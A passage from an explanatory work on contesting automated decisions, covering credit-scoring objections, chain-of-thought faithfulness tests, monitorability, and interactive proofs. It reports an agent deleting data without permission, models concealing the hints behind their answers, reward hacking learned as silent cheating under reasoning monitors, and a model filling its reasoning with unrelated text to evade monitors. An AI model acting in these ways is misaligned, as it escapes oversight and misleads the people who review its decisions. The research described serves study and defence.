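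Models can reach different decisions about an applicant for two reasons. Their estimates may fall just above and just below the threshold, which means that the applicant is borderline. Or the estimates may be far apart, say 0.1 from one model and 0.9 from another, which means that they are unreliable for people like her. The second situation is more worrying for a reviewer, and more data about the applicant may help resolve it.

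The applicant cannot produce any of this evidence, because the lender holds the training data and would have to pay for the extra models. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each person how much the models disagree, using models sampled at random and chosen without regard to that person's data. Without that last condition, a lender could pick models that agree with its refusal.

### Wrong data on file

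A simpler ground is that the lender had the wrong facts. Its file may list a job that the applicant has since left, count one debt twice or include a court judgment against someone else with the same name.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an error in an applicant's data makes a decision epistemically contestable if the model decides correctly when given correct data, the applicant can prove what her true data are, and the model returns the opposite decision when given those data. The first condition may be a generous assumption, but a lender can't easily reject it without also rejecting the model it uses for everyone else.

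The applicant has the payslip or the letter from the court, but the lender has the file and the model. She therefore needs to see what the lender recorded about her and to have the model run on a limited set of alternative inputs she chooses ("what-if" access). If correcting the data doesn't change the result, she has shown that the file was wrong but has no ground for reversing the refusal.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data or formula behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record shows too high a ratio of debt to income. That ratio might be wrong because of a typing error, an outdated figure or a wrong formula. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate her own and see that it already qualifies. But she learns nothing about the mistake if the bank tells her instead that a larger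 deposit would have been enough. Such errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them. Sending Aisha the record and asking whether it is right is easier and more reliable. The record should include the ratio as well as her income and debts, so that she can also spot an error in the formula.

An applicant can plead both wrong data and predictive multiplicity, but a reviewer cannot accept both proofs at once. The theorem about wrong data assumes that the model is reliable, which the multiplicity argument disputes, and the theorem about multiplicity assumes that the data in her file are correct. She can still argue the two grounds in the alternative, as lawyers often do, by asking the reviewer to consider one if the other fails.

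### Evidence the model never saw

A program rates a student's essay as probably machine-written, and her professor accuses her of cheating. The student brings earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the file's version history. The rating may have been as good as anyone could give from the text alone, but the professor now has evidence beyond the text.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. In the case of a refused loan, let $x$ be the data that the model used and $e$ the new evidence. The evidence overrules the refusal if

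$$P(Y=1 \mid x) \leq \tau \quad \text{but} \quad P(Y=1 \mid x, e) > \tau.$$

An applicant who presents new evidence accepts that the decision was correct on the old data but argues that it isn't correct on the fuller set. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the man's own finances, which nobody had assessed, might have been such evidence.

The argument for admitting such evidence rests on a principle associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem showing that if the decision-maker's probabilities are exactly right both with and without the extra features, using those features does not increase the number of normatively wrong decisions on average.

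That holds for a threshold of 0.5 but can fail for others. Suppose the bank lends above 0.55 and each applicant in a group has a 0.60 chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 40% of these decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the group into equal halves with chances of 0.52 and 0.68. The bank now refuses the lower half, which is wrong in 52% of cases, and approves the upper half, which is wrong in 32%. Overall, 42% of its decisions are wrong, up from 40%.

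The principle still holds if errors are weighted by their seriousness instead of just counted. A bank that sets its threshold at 0.55 treats a bad loan as worse than a wrongful refusal, in a ratio of 55 to 45. With those weights, the average weighted error per applicant in the example falls from 0.22 to 0.205. The bank makes more mistakes, but they are less serious on average, so by its own standard it was right to look at the evidence.

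The result is still only an average, and it has little bearing on an applicant who chooses which evidence to show. He may submit a letter promising him a raise and leave out the one announcing that his department will close. Under the principle of total evidence, the bank must consider both letters, so a reviewer who admits new evidence should also be able to ask what other evidence exists.

This is the easiest of the three grounds for an outsider to raise, because the applicant usually holds the evidence, but it may also be the hardest to settle. The bank has no model to estimate how much a promised raise changes the chance of repayment, so the applicant has to argue the point and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues would give such evidence the most weight where the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain.

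Huang and Grote give an example of how much knowledge a patient can need to contest a prediction. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but it does not fit Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. He can do this only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and many patients wouldn't.

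Some refusals are normatively wrong even though no evidence could have shown it at the time. For example, a lender may refuse a man a loan because everything in his finances made default look likely, but he wins the lottery the next year and would have repaid in full.

### When the result depends on something it should not

The Finnish tribunal used none of these three grounds. Gender and language may well help predict who repays. If they do, a refusal based on them can be epistemically correct, and correcting the file or training 99 more models would not change that. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, such as discrimination, but deliberately leave those grounds aside.

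Huang and Grote begin with discrimination, where they think a counterfactual can be strong evidence. How strong it is depends mostly on what the objector has to prove. If a rejected loan applicant complains that the bank misjudged her chance of repaying, a counterfactual only shows how the model would treat someone slightly different. But if she complains that the bank rejected her because of her gender, "had you been a man, we would have approved you" describes what the law forbids, and it concerns her own case, so nobody needs to know whether she would have repaid.

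A decision is harder to contest when the suspicious feature is not itself forbidden. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he must also show that his illness caused the poor result and had little bearing on the work. He had earlier job reports to support the second point. Another applicant with the same score, who would also have got an interview with a better one, might have no such reports and so be unable to make the case.

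Forbidden features can also act in combination. A non-white woman who was refused an interview might still have been refused if only her race or only her sex had been different, but have got one if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination. If each feature has two possible values, two features give three combinations to test, and five features give 31.

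Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times and with a case worker's help. This makes it harder for an employer to select harmless counterfactuals, and it uses things that only the applicant knows. However, applicants may not realise which of those things matter. Behm, for example, knew about his illness but may not have connected it with the test. A case worker who has seen similar complaints could suggest asking about it.

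Letting people query the model has drawbacks. Someone with enough queries might reconstruct the model, which is a trade secret, or infer sensitive information from it. Techniques that protect privacy work only if the number of queries stays small. People could also learn which answers to change on their next application, and since those who are already well off are best able to do this, it could deepen existing inequality. The case workers also need to be paid.

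A small allowance of queries still seems worth having, because a single query that changes a forbidden feature and reverses the outcome is enough for the applicant to demand a review. She does not have to prove that the model is free of discrimination, which she could not do with ten queries and 31 combinations. Huang and Grote suggest that she either start with the most plausible suspicion or spread her queries across different kinds of features. The first approach is probably better when the model uses few features.

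Her right to any of this is less certain. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably covers what-if queries, disclosure of predictive multiplicity and the submission of new evidence. They admit that this would burden lenders, but reply that a lender that cannot support challenges to its decisions perhaps should not automate them.

### When the objection is to the standard

A loan applicant may accept the bank's data and probabilities but still think its threshold for approval is too high. A student may think that a school should not punish the use of AI at all, or that it accuses too many innocent people by acting on weak suspicion. Evidence about the model cannot settle these objections, because they concern what the decision-maker is trying to do. To win, the objector has to point to a norm that binds the decision-maker and did not come from the system itself, such as a statute, a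 contract or the school's published rules.

Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defines accountability in a way that fits these disputes. One party is accountable to another if it owes the other a justification and may face a sanction when the other finds that justification inadequate. The justification need not reveal what led the system to its decision. *Justifiability and AI* argues that after-the-fact explanations are meant to reveal this but usually fail. A reviewer can assess the justification without solving that problem, as long as there is a norm to assess it by.

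One approach is to write the norms down as logic. Algocate, a tool by Henin and Le Métayer (2021), lets people contest a decision by citing norms and justifications, and generates evidence for and against it. Freiesleben and colleagues approve of the idea but think it is hard to put into practice, because someone has to specify all the norms completely and rank the strength of every argument. A welfare office that applies a detailed statute might manage this for its simpler rules, but nobody could do it for a decision about who would make a good colleague.

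Computational argumentation is a related but more flexible approach. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and calculates which ones survive. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes objections to a model's output, to its reasoning in one case and to the model as a whole. In its example, a lender requires continuous employment and counts any career break against that requirement. A mother refused a loan because she took parental leave could object to the refusal or to how the rule treated her leave. A regulator could object to the rule as it applies to everyone. The system would then need a way to revise itself, for example by adding an exception for parental leave.

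A rule is a better target than a list of influential features because, as in the example, only the rule shows the mother that the lender ignores the reason for a break. But like the dialogue that Dignum and colleagues propose, the method needs outside rules to settle which argument is stronger. Whether parental leave deserves an exception depends on equality law, or on some other ranking of values that both sides must accept. If the system is a learned model, the rules are only someone's description of it and may be inaccurate. Leofante and colleagues claim that argumentation is uniquely suited to contestable AI but leave the evidence to future work.

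Language models seldom come with such rules. Instead, their makers publish documents about how the models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. It also distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that others may change. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mainly on the model's judgment in weighing many considerations.

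These documents are very useful to someone challenging what a model did because they were written before the act. Suppose the agent at PocketOS had defended the deletion by writing that a quick repair mattered more than asking permission. A customer could cite the constitution, under which Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for would prohibit if asked. Crane would plainly have prohibited the deletion, so the customer would win the argument without having to discuss the value of quick repairs.

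However, the customer cannot make anyone rule on it. Neither document provides a hearing for outsiders, and the developer who wrote the text also interprets it and can amend it. The customer's contract is with PocketOS, which never promised that its agent would follow the text. The documents describe how a model should behave, so a passage that fits the act does not prove that the model acted for that reason.

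Published guidelines for a model help least when the model defends an act by a value judgment that the guidelines leave to it. For example, an agent that sorts rental applications for a landlord might reject a musician out of consideration for the neighbours. Under a system like Algocate, the agent's reason would not count unless the landlord had stated that norm in advance. With computational argumentation, the musician could attack the premise that he would disturb the neighbours by showing that he practises in a studio, but if he does play at home, somebody still has to rank the neighbours' quiet against his need for a flat. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should consider the interests of third parties, so he could argue that it weighed them badly but would struggle to show that it broke a rule. The Model Spec would help him more if the landlord had told the agent to judge only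 income and references, because the agent should have followed that instruction. The instruction would then be his best ground, but he could use it only if he could see it.

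## Whether the reasons a system gives are the ones that moved it

Suppose the musician shows that he practises in a studio, so the neighbours would hear nothing. He has disproved the reason the landlord's agent gave. But the agent may have rejected him because of his surname, and the remark about the neighbours may have played no part in the decision. If so, his next application may fail in the same way, even though he refuted the stated reason.

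Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation. The model reaches an answer first and then writes reasons that fit it. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the answer. Many current language models write a chain of thought, then a visible answer that may include reasons, and, if asked, a later account like the one Crane obtained. Most tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought because it can influence the answer, while a later account comes too late to influence the act it describes.

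Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe what faithful reasoning requires. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer has to depend on the steps and not on an unstated motive. The text also has to disclose every important cause, though it may leave out minor ones. They prefer that the reasoning also be correct but don't strictly require it, because a model may really have reasoned badly. If the agent had written "musicians are noisy, so reject him", that could be a faithful account of a poor decision.

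No single test covers all of these requirements. Each changes one thing and observes what happens to the answer or the text.

### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

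Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They ordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the ordering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two newer models that write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

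Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. One hint reported that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another claimed that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of five written hints, which makes 29,880 hinted runs. (A sixth hint only reordered the options.) In 10,276 of the hinted runs, the answer changed to the hinted option. The other 19,604 runs drop out, because a model that ignored the hint, or already favoured that option, had no influence to disclose. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning in the remaining cases and found an acknowledgment in 7,161:

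$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{hint changed the answer}} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} \approx 69.7\%$$

In the other 3,115 cases, about 30%, the model changed its answer after seeing the hint but gave other reasons for the new answer. Dividing the 7,161 faithful cases by all 29,880 runs would have given 24%, and the models would have looked much less faithful only because most hints did not change their answers.

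The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but they acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5% of such cases.

A low rate of mentioning the hint is good evidence that a model leaves out causes of its answers. A high rate is weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the other steps may not have affected the answer and the model may have omitted causes that nobody planted. The test can also overstate the problem. A model that wavers between two options may choose the hinted one by chance, and the test would count its failure to mention the hint as unfaithful.

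### Why the rates cannot be compared

Several groups have run hint tests on DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues cite a figure from Chua and Evans, and Young cites figures from Cornish and Rogers, who used 445 logic puzzles.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Share of cases with an acknowledgment |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, hints in the prompt | 59% |
| Young, five written hints, one judge model | 74.8% |
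| Young, same transcripts, keywords and a panel of judge models | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model since the earlier test. The gap between 74.8% and 94.8% comes only from the marking method. The second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel. The single judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention a professor and then present its answer as its own work. That reasoning passes the keyword check, but the single judge may reject it.

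Even the ranking of models changes with the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under keywords and panel but seventh under the single judge. A company that advertises a 95% faithfulness rate therefore tells a reviewer very little unless it also says which hints it used and how it marked the answers.

### What the visible answer leaves out

An affected person seldom sees the chain of thought and usually gets only the answer or a notice based on it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the chain of thought with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where one of 12 models had chosen a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Keywords related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The most extreme case was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose chain of thought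 contained such keywords 93% of the time, while none of its 819 visible answers did.

These figures are rougher than those from the judge model. The keywords include ordinary words, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", that can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and keyword matching can miss paraphrases. But these errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Young suggests that training which rewards only the final answer may teach models to leave such admissions out of that answer, without any intention to deceive.

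This makes the chain of thought worth keeping in the decision record. If the landlord's agent wrote "surname suggests he is foreign" in its reasoning and "concern for the neighbours" in its letter, the musician needs the reasoning. Usually only the landlord or the model's developer could have kept it.

### Early answering and injected errors

Another test is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) made Claude models answer after only part of their chain of thought, inserted mistakes into it, and paraphrased its steps. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task.

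Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a blunter version with five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. For questions a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Answers changed more often when they substituted misleading reasoning. Every model then changed more than half of its answers on spotting anachronisms, a task for which the models barely needed any reasoning.

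If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut, the model could have reached it without that text, but it may still have used the text the first time. Barez and colleagues describe how models often have several internal routes to the same result, so that another takes over when one is blocked. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone may have changed the answer.

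In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a wrong step carries through to the answer. They took a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, changed one step (for example, from 2 to 7), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could then continue as if the error weren't there, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, an error inserted into its written steps led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Its normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the written steps mattered more where the task was harder for it. Because the maths problems had received wrong numbers and the others wrong statements, Jia and Mu also swapped the types of error. Wrong statements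 in the easy maths problems led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases, while wrong numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic did so in 64.5%. The pattern held for a small Llama model but was weaker for a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to check its own work.

The 40.9% is not the share of faithful reasoning, because a model that notices an error and corrects it is also using its written steps, yet it counts among the other 59.1%. It is hard to say how often this happens, since the share of those cases that the judge model classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The test also shows only whether the text affects the answer, and text that does could still omit the most important cause.

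How difficult a decision is depends on the model, and many contested decisions are probably easy. Rejecting a rental application, for example, doesn't require a long calculation. These results come from exam questions and small models, but they suggest that stated reasoning is least dependable in such routine cases.

### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual test changes something already in the case, such as the applicant's surname, and leaves the rest alone, whereas a hint test adds an artificial hint. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common version in which only the user's stated opinion varies. If the opinion is irrelevant, the answer should not change with it. The method resembles the queries that Huang and Grote want applicants to put to scoring models, but here the tester also compares the result with the system's stated reasons.

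A language model may give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer proves little. Suppose the agent rejects the musician's file in 80 of 100 runs, and rejects the same file under a different surname in 20 of 100. If these are the true rates, at most 20 of the 80 rejections would have happened anyway, so the surname caused at least 60 of them, or 75%. If the reasoning in all 80 mentions only the neighbours, it is unfaithful in at least 60.

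This test comes closest to answering the musician's question, because it uses his own file and needs no access to the model's internal workings. However, the tester needs the same model version, the same instructions and permission to run them many times. The test also finds only the causes that somebody thinks to vary. Some changes are harder to make in isolation than a change of surname. If the tester changes his occupation, for example, the income on the file may no longer look plausible.

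### Probes of internal activity

A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded this list, $x$, just before the model began to write its reasoning. They averaged the lists from training cases that ended in "yes" and from those that ended in "no", and took the difference as a direction $w$. For each new case they measured how closely its activity pointed that way:

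$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \cos(x, w)$$

If the model settles its answer only while reasoning, $s$ should predict nothing. The measure of its success was the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. This was above 0.98 for every model on two of the tasks, anachronisms and judgments of social behaviour. It was only between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

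They then pushed the model's internal activity along $w$ while it was writing. This flipped more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the model invented facts to fit its new answer, once writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

This is the most direct evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, though it comes from models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. When Cox and colleagues repeated the steering on a model trained to reason at length, few answers flipped. Being able to read a model's answer early also doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect, since the model might have changed its answer if the reasoning had gone badly.

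In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which they treated as concepts. They identified the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed those concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall means the reasoning draws on the same concepts that support the answer.

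Overlap alone was a poor predictor, since cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than average to show an above-median fall. Some concepts that strongly affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, so a reader of the text could not have found them. An outsider could look for them only with access to the model's weights, which is a matter for auditors.

### Whether chain of thought counts as an explanation

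Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless somebody has verified it. One reason they give is that language models run many internal processes at once, while text presents one line of reasoning at a time. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate resembling a lookup table with a separate calculation. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Crane asked his agent a similar question, and the reply may likewise have described how such mistakes usually happen.

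They also worry about misplaced trust. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers relied on chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Other researchers think this standard is too strict for their purposes. They ask whether a reader can predict or detect the behaviour that matters, which they call monitorability. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues described monitoring chains of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. According to Young's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued the same year that the text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. For example, a reader who sees "I'll edit the test so that it passes" can stop the agent without knowing every cause of its plan.

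The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model cannot do some tasks without it. Someone who needs paper to multiply two long numbers will leave the working on the paper. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought to complete the task. The error tests and the probes also suggest that the text matters more on harder tasks. But models sometimes do better merely by writing meaningless filler such as dots, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from what the words say.

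The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring, and want people to keep using them that way. The critics' standard is right when an operator offers the reasoning as a defence of a decision, because a defence can fail because of what it leaves out. A landlord shouldn't be able to clear himself by producing reasoning that shows nothing wrong. The monitoring standard suits someone looking for signs of misconduct, such as the musician, who can fairly use a remark about his surname to demand an investigation.

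Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people rationalise too. They reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents, and that nobody normally trains people to separate what they say from what they think. Developers can train a model to do this, even by accident.

### What happens when training penalises bad reasons

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. If developers penalize a model when its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought.

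Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time and cheating passes 90% of the time. A monitor deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The average rewards are then

$$\text{honest: } 0.4, \qquad \text{cheats openly: } 0.9 - 1 = -0.1, \qquad \text{cheats silently: } 0.9.$$

Penalizing a model when its reasoning reveals cheating makes open cheating score worse than honest work, so at first the training may seem to succeed. But silent cheating gets the highest reward, and once the model happens to try it, training will reinforce it. The model then still cheats, but its reasoning looks innocent, so the developer has lost the evidence that would have revealed the cheating. Baker and colleagues observed this in an actual training run in 2025. As Barez and colleagues report, models whose reward depended on a monitor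 of their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy.

The outcome depends on whether the model can cheat without writing down the plan. If cheating this way worked only 30% of the time because the scheme was too complicated, honest work would earn more reward and the penalty would improve conduct. So the method is safest where models depend on their written reasoning, and becomes riskier as they learn to do more without it.

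Removing the penalty does not guarantee that a model's explanations will be faithful. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, and Young reports that the models came to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training models directly for faithfulness has only partly succeeded so far.

A legal duty to give reasons could create similar pressure. If a regulator fined lenders whose notices mentioned forbidden traits, a lender might train its model to write notices that avoid fines. The traits could then disappear from the notices but still affect the decisions. A regulator would do better to penalise lenders whose decisions fail counterfactual tests, because rewording the notices would not help a lender pass them.

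### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI measured this. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a yes-or-no question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor is given the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or both. Its score rises with the share of "yes" cases it catches and the share of "no" cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, as its name "g-mean²" implies, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

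The monitor did worse on Astra than on its predecessor at most reasoning lengths when given only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra's reasoning text being shorter, less informative and sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not everywhere. On some health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent medical rationale. However, Astra's visible answers to those questions cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A monitor given only actions and outputs also did better on Astra overall, though OpenAI thinks part of that gain is an artefact of the tests.

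Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI told models to solve problems while obeying a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When their reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about something else. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. Someone reading only that text could not tell how Astra reached its answer.

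OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading, so the penalty described above is probably not the main cause. It found that the increase in control went along with a growing ability to act without written reasoning. That fits the argument that as a model improves, fewer tasks are difficult enough to require it to write anything down. If so, monitorability may keep falling even at companies that never penalise a stated reason.

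OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in tests, and that it found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. When told to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly under such instructions. But the drop in monitorability also appeared when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. In a revision on 9 September, OpenAI clarified that it counts reasoning about graders and monitors only where the model writes it down, so a fall in that count could mean that the model behaves better or only that it writes down less of this reasoning.

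Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped" Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring fragile. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in control. It also says that, beyond some limit, it will not accept a further decline in monitoring without new ways to show that its models are safe.

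### What a challenger can do with an unfaithful reason

The musician cannot inspect the model, but he can start by checking the letter for inconsistencies. Barez and colleagues note that some unfaithful reasoning is visible in the text, as when a model calculates a side of a triangle as 16 and then uses 13 without comment. If the agent's letter praises his income and references and then rejects him, something is missing from it. The Vienna court found a similar mismatch in the Austrian credit case without any technical test.

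He can also ask the landlord to tell the agent about the studio and run the application again. If the agent still rejects him but now mentions his irregular working hours, the reason it gave about the neighbours was probably not decisive. This isn't conclusive, because each reason may have been enough on its own, but it justifies a closer look and further runs with a different surname. The second rejection also shows the danger of answering only the stated reason. A court would not let an American government agency replace its reasons like this, but a private landlord may not be bound by that rule, and a language model can produce new reasons faster than any applicant can refute them.

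If the law requires a system's stated reason to be its actual one, proof that it wasn't can be sufficient grounds for a challenge. The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet imposes this requirement, and Colorado's draft rules would impose it for housing decisions. Even without such a requirement, a mismatch between the stated and actual reasons is a good reason for a human to review the file.

An unfaithful reason doesn't make the decision wrong. The agent may have rejected the musician because another applicant had better references, and written about the neighbours only because it was a plausible reason to give. If he proves that the stated reason wasn't the real one, he may get an accurate explanation or a new decision. To get the flat, he needs an objection to the real reason, or a way to check the landlord's claims without relying on the agent's account.

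## Checking a system's claim without relying on its reasoning

Suppose the landlord says that the tenant he chose earns more than the musician. Two payslips would show whether that is true, though not whether income was his real reason. Nobody would have to trust the agent's letter or look inside the model to check the claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this "verifiability without transparency". A person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the evidence for it, without considering how the model reached it.

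Some claims can be checked in a minute by comparing two payslips. Others are much harder to check because they cover thousands of items or rest on an argument that the person could not have produced. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can test such a claim from a party that has far more and may be lying.

### A strong prover and a weak verifier

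In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weak verifier asks it questions. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random, so a prover defending a false claim is likely to get one wrong.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give a standard example. The prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier can't work this out alone. It secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the names of its points and asks the prover which network it came from. If the two differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy fits both equally well and the prover can only guess. If they repeat this 20 times, a false claim survives with probability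 $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million. The verifier never learns how the prover recognised the networks.

A procedure like this is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. The formal definition allows each kind of error up to a third of the time, because repeating the procedure can make both as rare as needed.

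Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it would take impossibly long. But Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the classical results assume a computation that someone has specified exactly. A scoring model is such a computation, so a lender could in principle prove that its model gives a certain score for a certain file. The classical results don't cover whether a contract clause is fair, because that question has no such exact specification.

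### A review by a fallible person

The verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that never makes a slip. Zhang and colleagues put a person in that role and a language model in the prover's. Their review runs as follows:

1. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. The model gives its initial answer, and the person asks a first question.
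3. The model supplies the detail requested, and the person checks it.
4. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows by a set amount.
5. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Otherwise they ask another question, up to a limit of $T$ rounds, after which they reject the claim.

A rejected claim may still be true, because the person checking it may have made a mistake or run out of rounds.

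A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, no matter how the model answers. Asking the model to clarify something uses up a round without adding evidence. The person checking the claim may still follow up on anything that looks suspicious, as long as they also ask a random question with a fixed probability in each round, but only the random questions count as evidence.

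Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

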